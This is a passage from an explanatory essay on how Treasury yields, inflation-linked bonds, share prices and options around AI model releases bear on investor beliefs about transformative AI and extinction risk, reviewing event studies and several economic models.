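Yields moved a lot in these years for other reasons, so 30 random dates could also show a fall. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi reran the regression 5,000 times, each time replacing the real dates with random trading days and keeping the number in each calendar year the same. The resulting p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect.

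This test assumes that release dates are random within each year, but companies may rush out a model when a competitor releases one. A second test therefore keeps the real dates, which preserves the spacing between releases, and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It can use only 22 of the 30 dates because it needs 199 days of data after the last release.

Average Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Andrews and Farboodi corrected the regression p-values in the table because they tested many maturities of both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS, any one of which could look significant by chance.

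| Releases | Comparison | 15-day windows | 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasts of general AI moved earlier | random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 after which forecasts of general AI moved earlier | shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasts of general AI moved later | random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
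| 13 after which forecasts of general AI moved later | shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence from all 30 releases together is moderate. The fall is significant at the 5% level in only one of the four tests, and it isn't significant even at the 10% level in the 30-day windows, which Andrews and Farboodi use as their baseline. They suggest doubling the smaller p-value to get a single figure for both window lengths, which gives about 0.08 for random dates.

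Shorter windows may suit the data better, since yields start to fall only 10 to 15 trading days before a release and the extra days in a longer window mostly add noise. But choosing a shorter window because of this pattern would mean choosing it after seeing the results.

### Good news and bad news about AI progress

Andrews and Farboodi separated releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them by using a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a demanding conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

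Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that made general AI seem closer. In the 15-day windows, ten-year TIPS yields also tended to fall more around releases that brought forecasts of its arrival forward more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In the 30-day windows, the correlation was 0.22 and not significant.

This correlation is less convincing because some of the release windows overlap. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out a day apart, so their windows contain almost the same changes in yields and forecasts. The correlation test treats them as two independent observations, although they are closer to one. Unlike the regression, the test does not correct for overlap, so its p-value of 0.003 is probably too small.

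If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have been bad news overall. Another Metaculus question asked whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and 0.5 points around the other 13. However, nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023. By late 2023, forecasters consistently put the probability above 95%, so we can learn little from their answers about how investors saw later releases.

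### Comparing Treasuries with TIPS

Under the interest-rate rule, a fall in yields could mean that investors had become less worried about extinction or less hopeful about unlimited abundance. Neither shift would alter the ratio between the prices of an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS with the same payment date. Andrews and Farboodi could therefore test whether these shifts fully explained the fall by checking whether that ratio had changed.

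The ratio did change in the 30-day windows, with ordinary Treasuries becoming more expensive relative to TIPS. The change was small for short maturities and larger for long ones, and it was at least marginally significant for bonds of nine years or more. Beliefs about extinction or abundance therefore can't fully explain the movement in yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may also have come to expect lower long-run inflation, which would make fixed dollar payments more valuable.

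The test does not rule out that such beliefs explain the fall in real yields. Investors could have lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction or abundance, which would reduce both yields equally, and separately lowered their inflation forecasts, which would reduce only the ordinary yield. The ratio would then rise, as it did. It could also rise without news about inflation if investors became more eager to hold bonds they can sell quickly, because ordinary Treasuries are easier to sell than TIPS.

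### How much beliefs would have had to change

To estimate how much investors changed their minds, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple version of the interest-rate rule. They applied it to forward rates, which are the rates investors can lock in today for lending between two future dates. They looked only at lending that starts ten years from now, because AI may take time to affect growth. For a loan of n years that starts then, the rule gives

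change in forward rate ≈ change in h + γ × change in g − ½ × γ² × n × change in the variance of g

Here h is the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, g is long-run consumption growth and γ is aversion to uneven consumption. A change in h, or in the expected value of g, shifts all these forward rates equally. Greater uncertainty about g lowers the rates on longer loans more, because the uncertainty builds up over time.

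Around the average release, TIPS forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points, almost equally across these maturities. In this model, such an even fall implies that uncertainty about growth played little part. The fall could be entirely due to h, with investors lowering their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points per release, or entirely due to growth, with investors lowering their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points if γ is 2. A mixture would fit equally well.

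These changes become implausible when multiplied by 30 releases. The annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so unless it rose between releases, it must have started at 2.93% or more, which is at least a 26% chance per decade. The 30-year real yield was only 1.42% in January 2023. If extreme outcomes accounted for nearly 3 points of it, impatience and growth together would have had to contribute a negative amount.

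The growth version is no more believable. It would require investors to have cut their forecast of long-run growth by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. If γ is 0.53, as the survey data from Chow and colleagues suggest, the cut would be about 5.5 points.

Multiplying by 30 exaggerates the total, however, because the model uses simple averages of the changes in the 30-day windows, not the regression that corrects for overlap. The 30 windows add up to about 1,800 trading days, but the whole period had only about 820, so the total counts many days at least twice. Even the figure for a single release is large. A fall of 0.098 points a year means an ordinary product update reduced the chance of extinction or abundance by nearly one percentage point per decade.

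Andrews and Farboodi also find their numbers surprisingly large. They consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss other models in which good news about AI can lower interest rates.

### Does a fall mean that investors believe in transformative AI?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi examined releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found that long-term yields fell. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted its abstract in September 2025 and answered "No" to the question in its title, whether markets believe in transformative AI. In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because yields on bonds with no direct connection to AI moved so much.

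A large reaction is evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy. But under the interest-rate rule, yields should rise when investors come to see explosive growth or extinction as more likely. Yields fell, which is evidence against the releases having made investors expect either one.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all of these results come from closed models, which their makers keep private. Other companies release open models, publishing the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can download, change and run the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the event study to 23 open and 24 closed models released between November 2022 and August 2025. The table shows how Treasury yields changed, in basis points, from the start to the end of 15-day windows.

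| Maturity | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 |

The falls in yields around closed releases are statistically significant at the 1% level for maturities of five years or more. The rises around open releases are less certain, and some tests can't distinguish them from the general trend in yields. TIPS yields show a smaller version of the same contrast. When Björkegren combines all 47 releases, the average change is close to zero. The simple model would then imply that AI releases had little overall effect on investors' expectations, and the implausible totals would disappear.

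The contrast between open and closed models is hard to explain because they use similar technology. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases with high and low performance scores, or between Chinese and other open models. Open releases may make investors expect more growth or more danger. Or they may encourage many more companies to borrow and invest in AI, which would raise interest rates even if beliefs about extinction stayed the same.

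Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yield changes between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. Combining open and closed models could have hidden a difference if the relationship between forecast changes and yields runs in opposite directions for the two kinds. Among closed models alone, yields did fall more when forecasts moved earlier, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which publish their models' weights, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

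Some open and closed models were released so close together that they provide almost no information about the contrast between the two types. OpenAI released its closed model o1 on December 5, 2024, and Meta released the open model Llama 3.3 the next day. OpenAI also released an open model two days before GPT-5. The windows around the two releases in each pair are nearly the same, so yields can't have risen around one and fallen around the other. The contrast has to come mainly from releases that were further apart, so it effectively depends on fewer than 47 events.

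### Bank failures and early leaks

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Bank failures usually make investors buy safe government bonds, which lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results when they excluded that release date or any other single date.

Leaving out March 14 doesn't remove the bank's collapse from the 30-day windows, though, because the collapse also falls in the window for Google's Bard, released on February 6. Andrews and Farboodi tried leaving out every set of two or three dates. Yields still fell around good-news releases in every case, but for some sets the fall was no longer significant. Yields also fell around good-news releases when 2024 and 2025 were analyzed separately. The bank's collapse can't explain those falls, although the 2024 result depends on only three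 good-news releases.

Other news doesn't seem to explain the falls either. Long-term yields still fell significantly around good-news releases after adjusting for stock market volatility, the tone of news coverage and surprises in economic data. The falls were also unusually large compared with those around randomly chosen dates of Fed meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions.

The timing is harder to explain, because most of the fall came before the release. In Björkegren's estimates, the 30-year yield had fallen by 12.2 basis points by the day before a closed release, out of a total of 17.6. It fell by only 1.2 on the release day. Leaks could account for this, but only if bond investors, and not just a few testers, learned something important up to three weeks early. On Polymarket, the price of a bet on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to rise only four days before the release.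 Rumors about a model's quality may spread earlier than rumors about its release date, but a fall that begins so long before the release could also have a cause unrelated to AI.

Shorter windows reduce the risk of picking up unrelated news. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by three finance researchers on The Two Cents, reports that across 17 releases the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 6.6 basis points over three-day windows and 9.0 over fifteen-day windows. Christensen and Rudebusch also used three-day windows, but their estimates of the long-run real rate fell by only about one basis point per release.

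This gap could arise partly because the ten-year yield also includes expected inflation and the extra return that investors want for holding long bonds. The investment company PIMCO estimates that a drop in this extra return explains about half the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. If so, investors' expectations of future interest rates fell by much less than yields did, and the simple model overestimates how far beliefs moved.

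### Releases and AI scares in 2026

Nobody seems to have published an event study of the models released in 2026. PIMCO comes closest. It counted 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a significant model. The forward real rate on five-year loans starting in five years fell by a total of about 100 basis points on those days, an average of 2.3 per day, but rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period.

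Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished this analysis in July, so it may include releases from early 2026. But PIMCO doesn't give the last date it used or test whether the total could be due to chance. If the rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, the total for 43 random days would have a standard deviation of about 39 basis points. A fall of 100 basis points would then be unlikely to happen by chance, though PIMCO's choice of which releases to count as significant could also have affected the total.

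Commentators have also examined two episodes that were not reactions to new models. On October 15, 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10%, despite two reports of higher inflation than expected. In *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) attributed the fall to worries about AI and growth. Three weeks later, investors sold AI shares over fears of tighter rules for data centers, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found essentially no effect on Treasury yields. Two episodes are too few to average out the effects of other news.

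The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth. AI could have raised yields overall even if they fall around model releases, since investors may raise their growth forecasts on other days.

The shifted-yields test needs 199 trading days of data after a release, so a model released in November 2026 can't be included until about September 2027. Frequent releases also leave few ordinary days for comparison. The windows around the 16 releases in 2025, which cover 15 trading days on each side, add up to nearly 500 trading days, about twice as many as the year contained.

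## Models in which progress in AI lowers interest rates

The interest-rate rule treats the economy as a single household, so AI can't make some people richer and others poorer, and it assumes that governments always repay their debts in full. These assumptions may be why the rule fails to explain the fall in bond yields around AI releases. Several economists have dropped one of them, and in most of their models good news about AI can lower yields.

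If these models are right, extinction risk is harder to infer from bond prices. The same news could make investors expect faster growth and fear extinction more, and the two effects on yields could cancel out.

### A race to own capital

Competition between households can also push interest rates much higher. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that AI replaces all human labor on the day it arrives. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share is proportional to

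(its capital / average capital)^λ

where capital means productive assets such as machines and data centers. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI income.

Households therefore compete to own capital before AI arrives. Bonds don't count towards a household's share of capital. If they paid the same return as capital, everyone would want to borrow to buy capital, so the interest rate has to rise until borrowing is no longer worthwhile. Because the households are identical, they all consume less and still end up with equal shares.

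The table shows real interest rates before AI arrives, assuming its arrival will make productivity growth jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. Maresca took the likely arrival dates from forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and by Metaculus, which gave near-term arrival a higher probability than Cotra did.

| How AI income depends on capital | 1 year, Cotra | 30 years, Cotra | 1 year, Metaculus | 30 years, Metaculus |
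|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| More than in proportion (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

If investors believed in this race, a 30-year real yield of 3.28% would be even stronger evidence that they don't expect transformative AI soon. It would be weaker evidence about extinction, which Maresca leaves out. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to compete for a share of its income. If every household were certain of that outcome, the race would stop and the one-year rate would probably return to about 3%. In this model, fear of extinction can therefore lower short-term rates by weakening the motive to compete.

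The evidence is mostly against Maresca's model of the race. Its households start by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Good news about AI should also intensify the race and raise yields, but yields fell around the AI releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

### Workers who rely on bonds

Maresca reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year later in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution posted, economic growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shares offer over safe bonds, grows from 6% to over 20%.

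Andrews and Farboodi explain how progress in AI can lower interest rates. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds may own few of these assets, and AI may also make their labor less valuable. They then expect to consume less, even though the economy as a whole will consume more, so they save more and accept a lower return on bonds.

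The interest-rate rule still works here if g is the growth of the bondholders' own consumption. With 1% impatience and γ = 1, bondholders who expect their consumption to fall by 1% a year will accept a real rate of zero. If everyone's consumption grew by 11% a year, the rate would be about 12%.

The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can buy the assets that gain from AI. In the 2025 model, every household can buy them, and a household that lends money instead gets a smaller share of AI income. In the 2026 model, the people who price bonds don't share in the gains, so AI threatens their income and they hold bonds as protection. The 2025 result also depends on bonds not counting towards a household's share of AI income. If bonds counted as much as capital, they would pay roughly the same return as capital, and that return falls as everyone saves more.

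Real workers are somewhere in between. Many can buy a few shares, but few own enough to replace a lifetime of wages. Workers may not set the price of US government debt, however. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, reports that foreigners held $9.3 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2025, about 42% of it through central banks and other official institutions. Central banks have no wages to lose to AI, so they don't save more for that reason, though pension funds may invest on behalf of people who do.

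The size of the effect is also a problem. In the abstract, Maresca describes the effect on yields as "negative and muted for all maturities". If the whole prospect of human-level AI lowers yields only modestly, it is hard to see why yields would fall by 10 basis points or more around successive product releases.

For these workers, an AI boom that halves their income is like a disaster that halves everyone's. If γ is 1, their fear of such a boom could cancel out the effect on yields of an equal fear of extinction.

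### Gains that go to people who save them

Yields can also fall without anyone becoming poorer. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which workers own no assets and spend their wages. Capitalists own everything else and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. When AI takes over workers' tasks, a larger share of income goes to capitalists, and their extra saving lowers yields. Wages still rise because workers have more equipment to work with.

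The capitalists' extra saving pushes interest rates down. In the long run, the real rate is

ρ / (1 + θ × W)

where ρ is impatience, W is the capitalists' wealth and θ is how strongly they want wealth for its own sake. Caballero doesn't consider extinction, but we can add it to the model. A constant extinction hazard h works like extra impatience, so the rate becomes (ρ + h) / (1 + θ × W). The table uses invented values: 4% impatience, and a θ for which θ × W starts at one third.

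| Capitalists' wealth | Rate with no extinction risk | Rate with a 1% risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3.0% | 3.75% |
| Twice as much | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Four times as much | 1.7% | 2.1% |

If AI doubles the capitalists' wealth and also adds a 1% annual risk of extinction, the interest rate stays at 3%, so someone using the ordinary interest-rate rule would miss the new risk. The effect of extinction risk on the rate shrinks as capitalists get richer, from 0.75 percentage points in the top row to about 0.4 in the bottom row. Capitalists enjoy having wealth as well as spending it, so they mind less that they may never get to spend it.

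But interest rates rise before they fall, because companies first compete for money to build data centers and power plants. Caballero argues that an economy with little AI capital can reach the wealthy state only if investors overvalue that capital for a while, which makes companies build more. If investors realize their mistake too early, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it started. If they realize it late enough, share prices fall but the data centers remain, and the capitalists are now rich enough to accept lower returns on them.

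If this is right, good news about AI should raise interest rates for the next few years and lower them only later. Caballero attributes the falls in yields around AI releases to news about that later period. But Andrews and Farboodi found that, around releases that were good news about AI, inflation-linked yields fell most at the shortest maturities. The shortest they measured was two years, a period in which the building boom should still be pushing rates up.

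In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, Horwich (2026) describes two ways AI is now pushing rates up. The first is spending on data centers, which fits the building phase of Caballero's model, although lower investment in housing offsets it for now. The second is that people are spending more because their wealth has grown. This counts against the model, at least in the short run, because the model's capitalists spend less during the boom to pay for it.

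Caballero's account and Maresca's 2026 paper both rely on AI making investors richer. Around good-news releases, however, the S&P 500 share index and the share price of the chipmaker NVIDIA mostly moved no more than around random dates. This is only weak evidence against the two accounts, because much of the gain could have gone to the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares the public couldn't buy at the time.

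### Faster growth and safer government debt

The finance researchers Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron drop the assumption that government debt is safe. In their post on The Two Cents, they argue that owning a Treasury bond is a bet on economic growth. The government repays its debt from future surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending except interest. When growth speeds up, tax revenue rises at least as fast as the economy, but much government spending doesn't. The cost of Medicare, for example, depends mainly on how many people turn 65.

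They base this on estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, which calculates the cost of government policies for Congress. If annual productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion, but spending on programs such as Social Security and Medicare falls by only $43 billion. The researchers then work out what faster growth would do to the value of US debt, which is about $32 trillion.

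| Extra productivity growth per year | Gain in the value of US debt | Gain if interest rates didn't rise with growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $1.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $6.5 trillion | $13.3 trillion |

In the middle column, real interest rates rise with growth, as the ordinary rule predicts. This removes about half the gain, but the improvement in public finances is still the larger effect. With 0.1 points of extra growth, Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, or by 101 according to another passage in the post. With 0.5 points, government debt would reach 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%.

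This account requires much smaller changes in belief than the ordinary rule. If 70 basis points correspond to 0.1 points of growth, the average fall of 9 basis points over fifteen days means that investors raised their growth forecast by about 0.013 points at each release. Over 17 releases, that adds up to 0.22 points, which is plausible for an important new technology.

Extinction risk would have an unusually large effect on the value of government debt. The government will probably run deficits until 2055, so the debt's entire value depends on surpluses after that date, which the researchers value at $44.6 trillion today. If investors saw a 10% chance that everyone would die shortly before 2055, those surpluses would be worth about $4.5 trillion less, a loss more than three times the gain from 0.1 percentage points of extra growth. This fear could raise yields even on bonds that mature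 much sooner, because the government repays old bonds by selling new ones, whose buyers must expect the later surpluses.

In these models, a little optimism about growth could lower interest rates enough to hide a substantial fear of extinction. A fall of 70 basis points would offset the rise that the ordinary rule predicts from a 7% chance of extinction within ten years.

The researchers name tax cuts as the main weakness in their argument. The US government ran surpluses in the late 1990s, but Congress used them up by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003. AI could also reduce the gain directly. Economists at Brookings and the Fed estimate in a working paper that AI could cut US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of this (reported in *Fortune* by Bove, 2026). If income shifts from workers to capitalists, as Maresca and Caballero assume,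 revenue might grow more slowly than the economy, because the US taxes wages more heavily than most investment gains.

### What insurance against US default adds

Investors can insure against a US government default by buying credit default swaps. If good news about AI makes the government more likely to pay its debts, this insurance should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that the prices of five-year swaps moved somewhat early in the windows around good-news releases, but otherwise changed about as much as they would around random dates. The five-year Treasury yield did fall, so the difference between the results for swaps and Treasury yields doesn't come from comparing short contracts with long bonds.

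This is evidence against the idea that investors had been worried about missed payments. But they could still have feared being repaid in dollars that buy less, and the insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation.

*Can U.S. Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig, 2024) studies days when the Congressional Budget Office published large cost estimates for new laws. Between 1997 and 2022, this news lowered the value of US debt by more than 20% in total. Yet Lustig reports that news about deficits had no systematic effect on the price of default insurance. Investors instead expected more inflation, wanted more compensation for holding long bonds and paid a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries. If insurance prices don't respond to bad news about public finances, their failure to respond to good news from AI is weak evidence against the fiscal account.

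Other prices provide better tests, and the results are mixed:

- **Inflation.** Good news for public finances should lower expected inflation. Around good-news releases, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields did narrow for the longest bonds, but it also narrowed around disappointing releases, when it should have widened.
- **Maturity.** News about deficits mostly affects long bonds, whereas inflation-linked yields fell most on short bonds around good AI news.
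- **Company bonds.** Yields on the bonds of financially strong companies fell too, although taxes don't back them. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between company and government yields would have widened. It narrowed slightly, though not significantly.

Faster growth could also have made companies safer, so the last result isn't decisive. But together the tests suggest that better public finances explain at most part of the fall in yields.

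### New goods

The interest-rate rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A person who already owns three cars gains little from a fourth, but might give up a great deal for a new drug that adds ten healthy years to their life. If AI produces many such products, an extra dollar will still be valuable in a rich future, and people will have more reason to save for it.

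In a simple version, people divide their spending equally among all available goods, and the value of an extra dollar depends on how much they already spend on each one. If the number of goods grows by n a year, the rule becomes

r ≈ ρ + h + γ × (g − n)

When consumption and the variety of goods both grow by 30% a year, spending on each good doesn't change, and growth has no effect on the interest rate. If variety grows faster than consumption, growth lowers the rate. The extinction hazard h still raises the rate by its full amount, because people must be alive to benefit from new goods such as drugs.

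Past growth also brought new goods, such as antibiotics and smartphones, but in the survey data from Chow and colleagues, real interest rates still rose by about half a percentage point with each extra percentage point of expected growth. If γ is 1, new goods have offset about half of growth's effect on interest rates. They would offset all of it only if AI increased variety relative to quantity much more than earlier technologies did.

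### Disasters that people expect to survive

AI news could also lower yields by making people more afraid of becoming poor, because a safe bond is especially valuable to someone who might soon be poor. This effect depends on people expecting to survive, since a bond is worthless to someone who will be dead. Economists used the fear of becoming poor to explain low interest rates long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

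The table shows how a 10% chance of each outcome within ten years changes the ten-year yield, in percentage points. In each survivable disaster, people's consumption halves.

| What might happen | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | +1.05 | +1.05 |
| Disaster, and the bond pays in full | −0.95 | −2.62 |
| Disaster, and the bond pays half | 0 | −0.95 |
| Disaster, and the bond pays nothing | +1.05 | +1.05 |

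A survivable disaster that halves consumption lowers the yield only if the government still pays more than half of what it owes when γ is 1, or more than a quarter when γ is 2. If it pays nothing, the yield rises by exactly as much as it would for extinction, so we can't tell from the yield alone which disaster investors fear. Default insurance could help, because someone who expects society to survive a government default will pay to insure against it, but nobody has a reason to insure against default in a world without people. A large rise in yields without a rise in insurance prices would therefore fit extinction better than a disaster that bankrupts the government. The same pattern would also fit an AI boom or higher inflation, though, and the insurance is useful only if the bank that sold it survives the disaster too.

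Investors may not always treat Treasuries as safe in a disaster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, between March 9 and March 18, 2020, the ten-year yield rose by 68 basis points. Lustig argues that yields rose because investors expected enormous government spending, although he accepts that hedge funds also had to sell bonds to repay loans. An AI disaster that required similar spending could raise Treasury yields at first, even if everyone expected to survive it.

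Fear of disaster doesn't explain the falls in yields around good-news releases very well. Worried investors should have wanted a larger reward for lending to companies, but the gap between company and government yields didn't widen. Share prices didn't fall either, but this is weaker evidence against fear, because in some models, such as the one in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors who fear losing out to AI buy AI shares as protection.

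Andrews and Farboodi point out that none of the explanations they consider clearly accounts for why yields fell around good-news releases but didn't rise around disappointing ones. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, and several could be partly right.

The table shows which way government bond yields move in each model. Most of the models don't include extinction or survivable disasters, so the entries for those two cases come from adding them to the model's basic mechanism.

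| Model | Faster growth from AI | Extinction risk | Survivable disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interest-rate rule | Up | Up | Down if bonds still pay |
| Race to own capital (Maresca, 2025) | Up sharply | Unclear, because fear weakens the race | Down if bonds still pay |
| Workers who rely on bonds (Maresca, 2026) | Slightly down | Up | Down if bonds still pay |
| Wealthy people who save their gains (Caballero) | Up during the boom, down afterwards | Up, but by less than under the ordinary rule | Down if bonds still pay |
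| Safer government debt (Kung, Lustig and Paron) | Down | Up, possibly by more than under the ordinary rule | Up if it badly damages public finances |
| New goods | Little change, or down | Up | Down if bonds still pay |

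## What stock prices can and cannot add

Share prices depend on expected profits as well as on interest rates, so a high stock market doesn't show that investors have ruled out extinction. A share is worth the sum of its future dividends, each discounted for the wait. If investors require a return R and dividends grow by g a year forever, the sum comes to

price / dividend = 1 / (R − g)

An extinction hazard h means that each future dividend may never arrive, which has the same effect as a higher required return:

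price / dividend = 1 / (R + h − g)

With a 7% required return, 3% growth and no hazard, a share costs 25 times its dividend. A hazard of 1% a year, or about 10% a decade, lowers the price to 20 times the dividend. One extra percentage point of growth brings it back to 25.

| Extinction hazard per year | 3% growth | 4% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 33 | 50 |
| 1% | 20 | 25 | 33 |
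| 2% | 17 | 20 | 25 |

A ratio of 25 is therefore compatible with both no risk and an 18% chance of extinction per decade. A temporary danger is even easier to miss. If investors see a 10% chance of extinction spread over the next ten years and none afterwards, the price falls by only about 8%, and an extra third of a percentage point of growth would offset that.

Comparing shares with bonds doesn't help, because extinction would wipe out the value of both.

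### When faster growth lowers share prices

The table keeps the required return fixed, but under the interest-rate rule, growth that makes everyone richer raises that return by γ percentage points for each extra point of growth. If γ is 2 and dividends grow as fast as consumption, an extra point of growth lowers the ratio from 25 to 20, as a 1% extinction hazard would. If γ is 1, the ratio doesn't change. If γ is 0.53, as in the survey data from Chow and colleagues, the ratio rises to 28.

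Researchers disagree about which case is realistic. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomists often use values equivalent to a γ above 1, while finance researchers typically use values below 1. Chow and colleagues also cite an estimate from the behavior of mortgage borrowers that is equivalent to a γ of 10, which would make share prices fall steeply on news of faster growth. For the market as a whole, extra growth can hide extinction risk only if γ is below 1. It can hide the risk more easily in a single company's share price, because the company's profits can outgrow the economy.

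Transformative AI might also produce enormous profits that never reach today's shareholders. Chow and colleagues, writing in 2023, note that AI companies may limit their investors' profits, as OpenAI then did, or promise to donate any windfall. A government might nationalize a company that developed such powerful technology. The company that succeeds may be privately owned, or may not exist yet.

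Some of these companies eventually go public. SpaceX, which Sherwood News describes as a space and AI company, was listed on June 12, 2026, at a valuation of $2.2 trillion, although it had not yet made a profit. Its listing adds that amount to the total value of public companies even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Land and raw materials have similar problems as indicators. They could become extremely valuable if AI can replace workers but not land or metals. But higher interest rates and fear of extinction would both push their prices down.

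### AI shares as protection against AI

Investors may also pay a high price for AI shares because they are afraid of AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen models a household that could lose much of its income in a sudden leap in AI productivity. Most of the gains go to people who own private AI companies, in which the household can't invest, but it can buy shares in public AI companies, which do well when it loses income.

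In the main example, the leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household as before. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by 20%. The household therefore values the AI dividends about ten times as much as it did before the leap, and the other dividends about four times as much.

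The table shows how many times its annual dividend each kind of share costs before any leap has happened.

| Chance of a leap per year | Chance that the leap kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.8% | 5% | 20.2 | 12.1 |

As the leap becomes more likely, both kinds of share become more expensive, even though the household expects to be worse off afterwards. Extinction risk weakens this effect because dividends protect the household only if it survives to spend them. If a fifth of leaps would kill everyone, AI shares cost 20.5 times their dividend instead of 26.5.

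The last two rows show how little these prices can reveal about extinction. The prices are almost identical, but the annual chance of extinction is 0.2% in one row and 0.04% in the other. The price depends mainly on the chance of a leap that people survive, which is about the same in both.

The household will also pay less for AI shares if it expects the government to tax the winners and share the money, because it then needs less protection. A new welfare policy could therefore lower the price of AI shares even if people's expectations of AI stay the same. AI shares should also become cheaper relative to other shares if more private AI companies go public, because the household can then buy better protection.

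It is unclear how much of the actual price of AI shares reflects this motive. Chen notes that the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But ordinary optimism about profits would also explain that, and many NASDAQ companies have little to do with AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that one of its three propositions is wrong as stated. That proposition concerns whether households would want to block AI, not the prices in the table.

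### Share prices around model releases

Unlike bond yields, share prices showed no clear response to AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and NVIDIA mostly moved as they would around random dates, whether the release was good news or disappointing. The exceptions were brief and came weeks before the release.

This could mean that investors learned little about profits from the releases. It could also mean that two effects canceled out, since a fall in interest rates raises share prices and a fall in expected profits reduces them.

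The test could also easily miss a real response. In the formula above, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the required return would raise share prices by 2.6%. If the S&P 500 moves by 1% on a typical day, it moves by nearly 8% over 60 trading days. The study period contains fewer than 14 separate windows of that length, so chance alone could easily shift the average by 2%. NVIDIA's price varies much more, so a response there would be even harder to detect.

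### What option prices say about a crash

Options seem more promising because some pay out only if a share price collapses. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. Suppose someone buys a put with a strike of $100 and sells one with a strike of $99. They receive $1 if the share ends below $99 and nothing if it ends above $100. The pair is almost the same as a YES share on a crash, so if it costs 8 cents, the risk-neutral probability of a crash is about 8%, ignoring interest.

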